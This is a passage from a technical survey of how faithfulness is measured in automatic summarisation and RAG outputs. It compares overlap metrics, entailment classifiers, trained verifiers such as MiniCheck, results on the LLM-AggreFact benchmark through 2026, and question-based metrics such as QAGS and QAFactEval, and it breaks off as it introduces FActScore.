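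Maynez and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because their trained annotators marked the exact words that lacked support. For each of 500 XSum articles, three annotators checked summaries by four systems and the journalist's own summary, which serves as the reference. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked at least one word in common. By this standard, 73% to 79% of each system's summaries contained hallucinations, as did 77% of the references. A system that adds the same unsupported details as the reference therefore gets a higher overlap score.

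Spearman's correlation with faithfulness across the individual summaries was 0.197 for ROUGE-1, 0.162 for both ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.190 for BERTScore, so comparing embeddings instead of exact words made no real difference. An entailment classifier reached 0.431, even though it was trained on pairs of sentences and was applied here to whole articles.

The averages for the four systems show how overlap can be right about the best system and wrong about the rest:

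| System | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Summaries without hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | 38.4 | 78.9 | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 32.3 | 75.7 | 20.7% |
| TConvS2S | 30.9 | 75.2 | 21.5% |
| PtGen | 30.0 | 74.3 | 24.7% |

Both metrics correctly rank BERTS2S first but reverse the faithfulness order of the other three systems. Each metric orders three of the six pairs correctly and three incorrectly, so tau is zero. Four systems are too few to prove much, and the overlap scores of the lower three did not differ significantly. Maynez and colleagues also had a fifth system, a version of GPT, but dropped it because of its poor overlap scores, so nobody measured its faithfulness.

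Its output does appear in their example about Zac Goldsmith and the London mayoral election:

| System | Content of the summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTS2S | Zac Goldsmith will contest the election | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| TConvS2S | The same, but with Goldsmith as a "former" candidate | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| PtGen | "Nigel Goldsmith", leader of UKIP, has become mayor | 45.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-Tuned | "Zac Goldwin", a Conservative MP, hopes to be Labour's candidate | 42.4 | 25.8 |
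| TranS2S | Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor", is the chosen candidate | 35.3 | 12.5 |

The accurate summary scores highest on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. On ROUGE-1, however, the summary in which a non-existent politician wins an election that had not yet taken place scores only about four points below the one whose error is the word "former". Its score of 45.7 is also far above PtGen's average of 30.0, so a developer looking through the scores would take it for one of the system's better summaries. On ROUGE-2 that summary comes last, but the "former" summary scores almost the same as the one with an imaginary MP who has joined the wrong party. The GPT summary also gained points for including "2016", which is in the reference but not supported by the source.

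Maynez and colleagues then used the entailment classifier to choose among the four systems' summaries of each article, keeping the one it rated most likely to follow from the article. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for BERTS2S alone. Average ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9, so a developer who relied on ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. Some fall was to be expected, since the other three systems had much lower ROUGE scores. After further training on the annotators' labels, the classifier chose summaries that were faithful 31.7% of the time and had an average ROUGE-1 of 37.3.

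They recommended using entailment metrics alongside reference-based ones rather than dropping references. A document entails its own first sentence, so a system could get a perfect entailment score by always copying that sentence, even if it conveyed little of the rest of the document.

### When systems score close together

Even for judging content, ROUGE is much less reliable than its overall correlations suggest. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) pointed out that researchers usually test a metric on systems of very different quality, then use it to compare systems that are nearly equal. In the papers they surveyed, new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail.

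They therefore recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other. The human scores were *SummEval*'s relevance ratings and, from a second collection called REALSumm, a measure of how much important content each summary included.

| Collection | Tau, all pairs of systems | Tau, pairs within 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.45 | 0.08 |
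| REALSumm | 0.73 | 0.0 |

A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered about 54% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance. BERTScore also did worse on close pairs. Its tau on SummEval fell from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

The estimates are rough because only about 24 of the 120 pairs formed by SummEval's 16 systems are within half a point. Deutsch and colleagues also warn that the human scores may not be precise enough to separate such similar systems, in which case no metric could agree with them well. Even then, there would be no support for treating a typical gain of half a point as an improvement. The thirteen systems in the study by Kryściński and colleagues all had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.5 and 41.6. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 40.2, which beat five of the ten abstractive systems and was very unlikely to introduce a false statement.

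Models with nearly equal scores can also differ greatly in accuracy. Wallace, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs*, trained five versions of BART to summarise the results of clinical trials, using the conclusions of published medical reviews as references. The five versions' ROUGE-L scores on the test set ranged from 0.265 to 0.269. A doctor then read 100 summaries by each version and rated how well their findings agreed with those of the reference. Depending on the version, between 34 and 54 of the 100 summaries showed moderate to strong agreement.

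The doctor's sample came from a separate set of reviews that the researchers had used during development. On that set, ROUGE-L ranked the five versions almost exactly as the doctor did. On the test set, ROUGE-L ranked the version with only 34 good summaries first, so the order evidently depended on which reviews were in the set. Across all 500 summaries, higher ROUGE-L scores went with better ratings, but the relationship was not statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.18). The ratings are also open to question. A second doctor rated some of the same summaries and agreed with the first hardly more than chance would predict (κ = 0.04), although the two ranked the versions in broadly the same way. The test should if anything have favoured ROUGE, because the doctors used the reference as their standard of truth.

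### What overlap scores can still do

Overlap with a reference remains useful for Lin's original purpose. Recall against a good reference reveals omissions, which a checker that looks only for unsupported claims would miss. Large differences in ROUGE are also informative. Deutsch and colleagues find it unsurprising that ROUGE correctly ranks two systems whose scores differ by 5 to 10 points, and they expect steady gains over several years to reflect real progress even if many of the individual gains do not.

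Overlap and faithfulness were much more closely linked in a 2026 clinical-note competition, the Beyond Transcription Challenge. Entrants built systems that wrote medical notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The organisers ranked the systems by Concept F1, which compares only the medical terms in a note with those in a reference. Separately, an LLM judge split each note into claims and checked them against the transcript. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (Olev and Alumäe, 2026) reports that, across 21 submissions, Concept F1 had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the judge's faithfulness scores and −0.93 with the rate of hallucinated claims.

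Counting only medical terms probably helps, because an invented drug lowers precision directly, whereas in ROUGE-1 it would be one word among several hundred. The references may also have been closer to their sources than XSum's, since an LLM-based system wrote them from the full transcripts. But the references and the notes compared with them then both came from LLMs, which may favour the same kind of note. Most of the conversations were also synthetic, including all 600 behind these correlations. Olev and Alumäe add that agreement on individual notes may be weaker than agreement on systems.

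Part of the correlation may come from easy comparisons, as in the tests that Deutsch and colleagues criticised. The organisers' baseline had a Concept F1 of 0.245, while the best system had 0.563. But some correlation remains among the strong systems. Olev and Alumäe list both scores for seven systems with a Concept F1 between 0.515 and 0.563, and both scores rank 16 of the 21 pairs in the same order.

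Olev and Alumäe had trained their own winning systems to maximise Concept F1. The notes stayed at about average length. Padding them with plausible diagnoses might have matched a few more terms, but it would also have lowered precision. The judge classed 0.08% of the best system's claims as hallucinated, the lowest rate in the competition. Matching terms would still miss an error like the one in Summary A, because "reports chest pain" and "denies chest pain" contain the same medical term. The judge classed only 0.16% of the best system's claims as contradicting the transcript, so such reversals were probably too rare in these notes to affect the ranking much.

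## Entailment classifiers and trained verifiers

In the XSum test by Maynez and colleagues, an entailment classifier agreed with human labels much better than ROUGE or BERTScore did. The classifier checks whether the source supports the summary's claims, while ROUGE and BERTScore measure how closely the summary resembles a reference written by a person. The classifier needs no reference, so an evaluator can use it to check any text that comes with a source, including an answer that a RAG system has just produced.

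An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. To check faithfulness, the evaluator supplies the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. The model computes a score *z* for each of three classes: entailment, contradiction and neutral (neither of the two). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(*k*) = e^(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)

Scores of 3 for entailment, 1 for neutral and −1 for contradiction give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Most checkers keep only the entailment probability and pass the claim if that probability is above a threshold, often 0.5. Neutral and contradiction both count as failures, since an invented price for the bridge is as unfaithful as a reversed vote. A probability of 0.87 can be read as meaning that 87% of such claims are supported only if someone has checked the model's probabilities against labelled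 claims of the same kind and found that they match.

### Why the first attempts failed

A summariser usually generates many candidate summaries and outputs the one with the highest probability. In 2019 Falke and colleagues let five NLI models choose among the candidates instead. For each sentence *s* in a candidate, they took the highest entailment probability that any single source sentence *d* gave it, and then averaged over the candidate's *n* sentences:

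score = (1/*n*) Σⱼ max_*d* P(*d* entails *s*ⱼ)

They collected labels for five candidate summaries of each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both faithful and unfaithful summaries, so the choice among them mattered. The summariser's first choice was unfaithful in 42.1% of these cases. Two of the NLI models chose unfaithful summaries more often than that, and one of them, at 51.4%, was no better than a random choice. Two others did slightly better than the summariser, and BERT, trained on a standard NLI collection called MNLI, chose an unfaithful summary in 28.0% of cases.

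The researchers then tested ESIM, one of the two models that had helped slightly, on 100 new articles, and the share of unfaithful summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM replaced an unfaithful summary with a faithful one 11 times and did the reverse 14 times. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, but the test showed no sign of improvement. The test did not include BERT, the most promising model, because it was not available.

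One of their examples suggests that shared words misled the models. A news report said that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser and his wife had opened for inspection a day after his death. A generated sentence claimed that it "was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five models gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Nearly all of its words come from the source, and Falke and colleagues cite evidence that NLI models rely on shared words as a shortcut. A model that does this has the same main flaw as ROUGE, even though it compares the sentence with the source.

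Kryściński and colleagues got an even worse result when they trained BERT on MNLI and tested it on whole news articles paired with single summary sentences. Its balanced accuracy was 51.5%, barely above chance. Training on FEVER instead, a collection of claims about Wikipedia, gave 52.1%. News articles are much longer than the premises in MNLI, which are mostly single sentences. The researchers had also removed the neutral examples before training, so the models had never seen a claim that the source neither supported nor contradicted.

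### FactCC: training on artificial errors

Kryściński and colleagues concluded that a checker needed training examples from the same kind of text it would check. Human labels were too expensive, so they wrote a program that made the examples from CNN/DailyMail articles:

1. It picks a sentence at random from an article. The article obviously supports this sentence.
2. It makes a paraphrase by translating the sentence into French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and back into English. The paraphrase also gets the label "supported".
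3. It makes unsupported versions by swapping a name for another name in the article, a number or date for another one in the article, or a pronoun for another of the same type, or by adding or removing "not".
4. It repeats or deletes occasional words in the examples without changing their labels, because the summarisers of the time made such slips.

This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them unsupported. The researchers trained BERT on them to classify a sentence given the whole article. This classifier, FactCC, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 summary sentences they had labelled themselves. A second version also marked the words that seemed wrong and the passage of the article to compare them with. Crowd workers who saw these marks finished 21% faster, and their agreement rose from a κ of 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

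FactCC did much worse on datasets other than its own. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested it on six collections of labelled summaries. It scored 75.9% on the FactCC test set but between 57.6% and 63.1% on the other five. Its average across all six was 62.8%, hardly better than the 61.3% of an ordinary NLI model applied to whole articles.

The way the program made errors probably explains much of this. Every swapped name or number comes from the article itself, so the training data contain distortions of the source but none of the additions common in XSum summaries. Some swaps also produce sentences that are odd on their own. In one training example, a sentence about the football coach Guy Luzon became "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said on Monday". A classifier can learn that Bordeaux is an unlikely name for a coach and reject the sentence without checking the article. Kryściński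 and colleagues read through FactCC's mistakes and found that most involved violations of common sense, which people notice easily but nobody knows how to produce with a rule.

Later training sets relied less on such rules. *TrueTeacher* (2023), for instance, uses an LLM to label summaries written by other models, so its training data contains errors that summarisers actually make.

### SummaC: comparing sentence with sentence

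Laban and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on the length of the input. NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of sentences, and in pilot experiments they failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. They can also fail on short texts. One model gave a four-sentence document and its three-sentence summary an entailment probability of 0.91, although nothing in the document supported the summary's last sentence.

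Their method, SummaC, splits both texts into sentences and runs the NLI model on every pair. The entailment probabilities form a matrix with one row per source sentence and one column per summary sentence. The simpler version, SummaC-ZS, takes the maximum of each column and then the mean of the maxima. With invented probabilities, the news item about the bridge might give this matrix:

| Source sentence | "Councillors voted for the bridge." | "Work on the bridge approved on Tuesday starts in March." |
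|---|---|---|
| "The council approved the bridge on Tuesday by seven votes to four." | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| "Work will start in March." | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| **Maximum** | **0.95** | **0.30** |

The score is (0.95 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.625. The summary is faithful, but its second sentence merges two source sentences. One gives the approval and the day, the other gives the month, and neither alone entails the whole summary sentence. SummaC-ZS therefore scores the summary sentence much as it would an invented one.

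Taking the mean causes the opposite problem in longer summaries. If nine sentences have a maximum of 0.95 and one has a maximum of 0.05, the mean is 0.86, so a summary with one invented sentence can pass easily. Taking the minimum would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

The other version, SummaC-Conv, uses the whole column instead of only its maximum. It counts how many probabilities fall into each of 50 equal intervals, and a small trained layer converts the counts into a score for the sentence. Laban and colleagues trained this layer on 10,000 of FactCC's artificial examples. Across the six collections, SummaC-Conv had an average balanced accuracy of 74.4% and SummaC-ZS 72.1%, compared with 69.4% for the best earlier method, the question-based QuestEval. On FactCC's own test set, SummaC-Conv reached 89.5%. It processed about 430 articles a minute on one graphics processor (GPU),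 compared with 23 for QuestEval.

Sentence pairs cannot be the whole explanation for this success, because Falke and colleagues had already used them, with the same maximum and mean. The NLI models had improved in the meantime. When Laban and colleagues put the weakest of Falke's five types of model into SummaC-ZS, it scored only 56.9%. Their best model had trained on MNLI and on VitaminC, a collection based on factual corrections to Wikipedia, in which a small change of wording often decides the label. The extra training also made splitting the text much less important:

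| What SummaC-ZS compares | Model trained on MNLI | Model trained on MNLI and VitaminC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole article with whole summary | 56.4% | 72.1% |
| Whole article with each summary sentence | 57.4% | 73.1% |
| Each article sentence with each summary sentence | 70.3% | 72.1% |

Splitting both texts adds about 14 points for the model trained on MNLI alone. It doesn't help the other model, which does slightly better with the article left whole.

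### TRUE: the same test for every kind of metric

By 2022 researchers had tested their metrics on different data with different measures, so it was hard to tell which worked best. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022) converted 11 existing datasets to one format, in which each example has a source, a text and a yes-or-no label for whether the whole text is consistent with the source. Five of the datasets contain summaries, three contain chatbot replies based on a given passage, two contain claims to verify, and one contains paraphrases. The conversion was strict; for example, a summary from *SummEval* counted as consistent only if all three experts had given it 5 out of 5.

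They compared metrics by AUC. The averages below cover nine datasets, excluding VitaminC and FEVER because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples derived from FEVER.

| Metric | Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| T5-11B trained on ANLI | Entailment, whole text | 0.815 |
| SummaC-ZS | Entailment, sentence pairs | 0.814 |
| Q² | Questions and answers | 0.807 |
| BARTScore | Probability of the text given the source | 0.722 |
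| BERTScore | Matching embeddings | 0.714 |
| QuestEval | Questions and answers | 0.714 |
| FactCC | Classifier trained on artificial errors | 0.667 |
| Word-overlap F1 | Shared words | 0.638 |

Honovich and colleagues compared each text with its source instead of a reference, which gave the overlap metrics more information than they usually have. The metrics still did poorly, except on BEGIN, a set of chatbot replies, where BERTScore came first with 0.879. Faithful replies in BEGIN shared many more words with the source than unfaithful ones did, so counting words was enough to tell them apart.

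Question-based metrics generate questions from a text and compare the answers found in the text with those found in its source. Q² performed nearly as well as the two leading entailment metrics, while QuestEval did no better than BERTScore. Q² and the entailment metrics made different mistakes, and averaging the scores of the top three metrics raised the AUC to 0.860. Model size mattered about as much. T5-11B has 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and a smaller version scored 0.768.

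All three leading metrics did worse when the source was longer than about 200 words. They also missed small errors in mostly correct texts. In one example, French police had questioned the wife of a presidential candidate over claims that she was paid for fake work, but the summary stated that she "worked illegally". Most of the summary's details were right, so scores averaged over its parts stayed high.

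Some of the metrics' apparent mistakes were errors in the human labels. Honovich and colleagues read 80 examples where all three metrics disagreed with the human label, and judged the label wrong in 35 of them. In a random sample of 100 examples, 10 labels were wrong. An AUC of 0.81 therefore somewhat understates how well these metrics perform, but measuring by how much would require relabelling the data.

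### AlignScore, MiniCheck and the problem of long sources

Verifiers developed from 2023 on include AlignScore and Vectara's HHEM classifier, which is known from a public ranking of models by hallucination rate. AlignScore uses RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore's developers converted data from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation, into 4.7 million training examples, each a pair of texts with a label or score for how well they match.

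In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) showed that a verifier could do better with under 1% as many examples. They used GPT-4 to write most of the material, and they made unsupported examples by changing the source instead of the claim. One example claim is that the Tijuana Stadium has a capacity of 3,000. GPT-4 wrote a document that supports this only when two facts are combined: the stadium used to hold 1,500 people, and renovations had doubled its capacity. It then wrote a second version that leaves out the renovations and so no longer supports the claim.

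The same claim is supported in one example and unsupported in the other, so a model cannot learn to recognise errors from the claim alone, as it could with "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The model also has to combine information from different sentences, which SummaC-ZS cannot do. Omitting a sentence often left the claim supported, so GPT-4 rejected 53% of the documents intended to be unsupported.

A second procedure began with real news articles. GPT-4 wrote a one-sentence summary of each third of an article, and the researchers deleted the article's sentences one at a time while GPT-4 checked which facts in the summary still had support. The two procedures produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI, an NLI collection that people wrote to fool existing models. The three researchers labelled 80 of the synthetic examples by hand and found that about a fifth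 of the automatic labels were wrong. Even so, adding the synthetic examples raised the main model's average score on the researchers' benchmark from 59.9% to 74.7%. This model is called MiniCheck-FT5.

Both verifiers split a long source into chunks and check the claim against each one. The chunks end at sentence boundaries and have about 350 words in AlignScore and about 500 in MiniCheck-FT5. As in SummaC, the claim's final score is its highest score on any chunk. MiniCheck-FT5 would split a 1,700-word web page into about four chunks. If the first chunk gives the stadium's old capacity and the last describes the renovations, neither chunk alone supports the claim, and the verifier wrongly rejects it.

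Small chunks also give a verifier more chances to accept a false claim. Suppose it has a 2% chance of wrongly finding support for the claim in any one chunk, independently of the others. With four chunks, the claim has about an 8% chance of passing. If each chunk is a single sentence and the article has 33 sentences, the average in FactCC's test set, the chance is 49%. Larger chunks reduce both problems, but they give the model more text in which to overlook a detail.

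### LLM-AggreFact from 2024 to 2026

To test MiniCheck, Tang and colleagues combined ten datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It covers summaries of news, interviews and council meetings, answers from search engines and RAG systems, steps in chains of reasoning, and Wikipedia sentences with the pages they cite. People labelled every claim, and the researchers left out datasets with planted errors. A checker's score is its average balanced accuracy across the datasets. Most checkers use a fixed threshold of 0.5, whereas Laban and colleagues had chosen a separate one for each dataset, which users can't do without labelled data. With a fixed threshold instead of separate ones, SummaC-Conv's score fell from 71.3% to 62.1%, while MiniCheck-FT5's fell by only 0.4 points.

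| Checker (2024 results) | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy | Cost of checking 13,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed | 11 billion | 61.0% | $7.39 |
| SummaC-ZS | 60 million | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not public | 74.1% | $165 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 770 million | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| GPT-4 | Not public | 75.3% | $107 |

MiniCheck-FT5 scored within a point of GPT-4 and cost less than a four-hundredth as much. T5-NLI-Mixed, the largest specialised model, was trained on 1.7 million NLI examples but came last in this table, so neither size nor the amount of training data was enough by itself for a high score.

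These scores are now out of date. Later in 2024, Bespoke Labs released Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. Its training data came from the open model Llama-3.1-405B and a selection process that the company keeps secret, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. LLM-AggreFact's maintainers also added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which contains answers and summaries from RAG-like tasks. Most checkers score well on RAGTruth, so averages from before and after the change are comparable only if it is left out. The scores for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and those for the 2026 models come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

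| Checker | Released | Parameters | Original ten datasets | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 2024 | 0.77 billion | 74.7% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Not public | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 2024 | 7 billion | 76.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 32 billion | 76.7% | 77.6% |
| nimble-v4 | 2026 | 9 billion | 76.7% | 77.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 27 billion | 78.4% | 79.5% |

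Bespoke Labs also made the two nimble models, which it calls decision models. Given a question with a fixed set of answers, they output a probability for each answer without writing any text. Models of this type held the top five places on the leaderboard in mid-November 2026. On the original ten datasets, though, the 9-billion-parameter model is level with the 7-billion-parameter one from 2024. The leader has 27 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as MiniCheck-FT5, but scores less than four points higher.

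GauntletScore, the system that Hobbs and Hinson built and sell, scored 79.51%, just above nimble-v4-max. It combines two decision models with a general-purpose LLM, and it needed the more expensive LLM for about four claims in five. Its margin of error is about one point either way, so the leading systems are effectively tied. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the LLM alone scored 79.6%, and the two decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8%. So verifiers have stayed close to general models on this benchmark, although both have improved.

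LLM-AggreFact may no longer be able to show larger differences between models. Its test labels are public, so any recent model could have been trained on them. On ExpertQA, one of the ten original datasets, MiniCheck-FT5 scored 59.0% and GPT-4 59.2% in 2024, and the six leading models of November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Two years of progress are unlikely to have helped on nearly everything except this one set, so its labels or sources are probably at fault. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 84 on the ExpertQA claims that Seo and colleagues kept after removing unsuitable ones. When they cleaned up the labels, larger general models also moved ahead of MiniCheck, so those models may have a real advantage that LLM-AggreFact doesn't show.

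The average also doesn't show how many errors get through. The better of the two decision models in GauntletScore passed 89% of supported claims but caught only 67% of unsupported ones. On the news summaries of AggreFact-CNN, where it had to judge several sentences at once, it caught 21 of 57. GauntletScore caught 33, partly because it checked each sentence separately. On RAGTruth, the decision model caught about 1,000 of the 1,269 unsupported claims but also flagged about 1,100 of the 15,102 supported ones, so more than half of its warnings were false even though its balanced accuracy on that dataset was 86%.

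### When a small verifier is the better choice

**Cost.** A checker has to run many times for each answer. Tang and colleagues give the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Comparing every fact with five passages takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. At 2024 prices, a service that produced 10,000 such texts a day, with 150 checks each, would have paid about $28 a day for MiniCheck-FT5 or about $12,300 for GPT-4. LLM prices have changed since then, and LLMs can be used more economically. When Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge all the sentences of a summary in one request, the cost fell by 60% with almost no change in accuracy, but this works only if the sentences share a source.

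**Latency.** The $0.24 in the table covers 18 minutes on one GPU, during which MiniCheck-FT5 checked about 12 claims a second. That is fast enough to monitor typical answers live, and the speed is just as useful in training. The 27-billion-parameter models that now lead the benchmark need much more computing power per claim, so a team that needs speed may prefer an older, smaller model that scores a few points lower.

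A hospital can run a downloadable verifier on its own computers, so patient records never leave the building. But many of the strongest general models are available only through their makers' servers.

A team that keeps a copy of a verifier can use it to score both this year's summaries and next year's, and any change in the scores then comes from the summaries. Hobbs and Hinson warn that it may be impossible to repeat their test exactly, because the companies that host the three models it used can change or withdraw them.

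A small verifier is a poor choice when the evidence is spread over a long source or several documents, or when the text is not in English, since MiniCheck's training data were all English. Verifiers also have biases that an average score does not reveal, and most return a number without a reason. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a compact verifier that writes a few sentences of reasoning before its yes or no. Training took a single pass through the data on one GPU, so a team could adapt such a model to its own documents without much compute. Writing out the reasoning makes each claim take longer to check.

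Verifiers can also handle the easy claims and leave the rest to a larger model. In the test of GauntletScore, the two decision models both judged a claim supported with high confidence in 5,911 of 29,320 cases, and they were right in 98.7% of them. Passing claims at random would have been right about 78% of the time, since that is the share of all claims that were supported. The other four fifths of the claims still went to the general-purpose LLM.

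## Breaking a text into questions or claims

An editor can't tell from an average score such as SummaC's which sentence of a summary is wrong. A yes-or-no verdict also hides how much of a text is supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two biographies, one with two thirds of its facts supported and the other with a tenth. Both fail if every fact must be supported. Even a sentence can be too large a unit to judge. In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study, sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

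Long statements can also mislead the checker. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), an NLI model may pass a three-part statement when the evidence strongly supports two of the parts but contradicts the third.

To avoid these problems, researchers split a text into either questions or claims.

### Comparing answers to questions

QAGS (pronounced "kags") rests on the idea that a faithful summary and its source should lead to the same answers. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, describe four steps:

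1. Software picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary.
2. A language model writes questions that have these phrases as answers. Filters remove duplicates and questions that a second model cannot answer, and the metric keeps the 20 most probable of the rest.
3. The second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source.
4. The metric compares each pair of answers by the F1 of their shared words, as in ROUGE-1, and averages the results.

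FEQA (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) needs only one round of question answering. It hides a phrase in a summary sentence, generates a question about it, and compares the phrase with the answer a model finds in the source.

Such a metric might generate the questions below for the news item about the council's bridge. The first summary names the wrong body, Summary A reverses the decision, and Summary B is faithful. The scores exclude the word "the".

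| Summary | Question | Answer from summary | Answer from source | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The government approved the bridge." | Who approved the bridge? | The government | The council | 0 |
| | What did the government approve? | The bridge | The bridge | 1 |
| A: "The council rejected the bridge on Tuesday." | Who rejected the bridge? | The council | None, or "the council" | 0 or 1 |
| | When did the council reject the bridge? | Tuesday | None, or "Tuesday" | 0 or 1 |
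| B: "Councillors voted for the bridge." | Who voted for the bridge? | Councillors | The council | 0 |
| | What did councillors vote for? | The bridge | The bridge | 1 |

The first question exposes the wrong word, "government". The error in Summary A is harder to catch because it is in the verb, and the metric's questions are only about names and noun phrases. The metric catches the error only if the answering model detects that there is no rejection in the source. A model that only matches words will answer "the council" and "Tuesday", which gives Summary A a perfect score. The faithful Summary B gets 0.5, the same score as the summary that names the wrong body, because "councillors" and "council" are different words.

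Wang and colleagues had three crowd workers check each sentence of 474 news summaries, and scored each summary by the share of its sentences that most workers accepted. On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 0.55 with these human scores, and the best overlap metric had 0.30. On XSum the figures were only 0.17 and 0.13. Because the human scores gave partial credit, this test does not show how well QAGS follows the strict rule. FEQA was tested on single sentences, with correlations of 0.32 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.26 on XSum. No other metric in that comparison had a significant correlation on XSum, but the only entailment model compared was ESIM, which had also failed to help Falke and colleagues. Maynez and colleagues, who included a stronger entailment classifier in their comparison, found only a weak correlation for their question-based metric.

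### How the errors compound

A question-based metric can fail when it writes a question, when it answers it, or when it compares the answers. Wang and colleagues examined 400 questions about XSum summaries, with both answers to each:

- 8.75% of the questions made no sense, and another 3% had no answer in the summary.
- The model gave a wrong answer from the summary for 1.75% of the questions, and from the article for 32.5%.
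- For 8%, both answers were right but F1 missed the match. Asked where researchers had found some mummified birds, the model answered "ancient Egypt" from the summary and "six separate catacombs" from the article.

If these faults occurred independently, about 54% of the questions would have none of them (0.9125 × 0.97 × 0.9825 × 0.675 × 0.92). Averaging over many questions still gives a usable score, since some of the faults lower the scores of good and bad summaries alike. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation rose from 0.42 with five questions per summary to 0.58 with fifty. But a mismatch on a single question is weak evidence of an error, so the method is less reliable at showing where the errors are, which is its main attraction.

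Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions and found that 94% were sound, but the answering model handled only 78% correctly. It often answered questions that had no answer, or reported no answer when there was one.

QuestEval added a second set of questions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, wanted to measure completeness as well as faithfulness, so they also generated questions from the source and checked whether the summary answered them:

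precision = average F1 over the questions from the summary

recall = Σ *W*(*q*) × P(the summary answers *q*) / Σ *W*(*q*), over the questions *q* from the source

The weight *W*(*q*) is a trained model's estimate of how likely a human-written summary is to answer *q*. The final score combines precision and recall as F1 does. Summary B would lose points because it doesn't answer "When will work start?", although the omission doesn't make it unfaithful. Precision alone had a correlation of 0.47 with SummEval's consistency ratings, and the full score had 0.42. For the relevance ratings, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.39. The extra questions made QuestEval a better measure of overall quality but a worse one of faithfulness.

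### QAFactEval and the decline of questions

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, tested each component separately, using the six collections of labelled summaries that Laban and colleagues had assembled for SummaC. The best combination had a balanced accuracy of 77.5% on the validation data. They then replaced one component at a time:

| Component | Best choice | Replacement | Result with replacement |
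|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | Noun phrases | Names only | 66.4% |
| Question writer | BART trained to rephrase statements | T5 trained on a question-answering set | 67.0% |
| Answering model | Electra-large | UnifiedQA-base | 75.7% |
| Comparison of answers | Trained similarity model | Exact match | 68.4% |
| Handling of unanswerable questions | Drop those the summary can't answer; give zero to those the source can't | Neither | 67.4% |

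Most summaries contained about three names but more than ten noun phrases, so questions about names alone left much of the text unchecked. The best question-generation model produced clumsy questions that stayed close to the summary's wording. For a summary about the football pundit Paul Merson, it generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answering model returned the right phrase, "Townsend's call-up". A more fluent model generated "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", which led to the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad", a poor match for the summary.

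QAFactEval scored 77.8% on the test data and QuestEval scored 68.2%. Fabbri and colleagues report the difference of 9.6 percentage points as a 14% improvement, measured relative to QuestEval's score. Part of the improvement probably comes from dropping QuestEval's questions about completeness, and part from tuning the components on validation data from the same collections as the test data.

The best entailment metric in the same test reached 75.7%, only two points lower, using a single model and no questions. Combining QAFactEval with an entailment metric raised the score to 79.5%, but this required human labels from each collection. LLMs then made a simpler method possible, because they could list a text's claims directly. When Min and colleagues compared the two approaches, asking an LLM whether a claim was true worked better than generating a question and comparing answers. They attributed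 this to their lack of control over the content of the questions. Claims also cover verbs, which QAGS could check only indirectly through its questions.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

FActScore splits an answer into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. For an answer *y* with a set of atomic facts *A*, and a knowledge source *C*, the score is:

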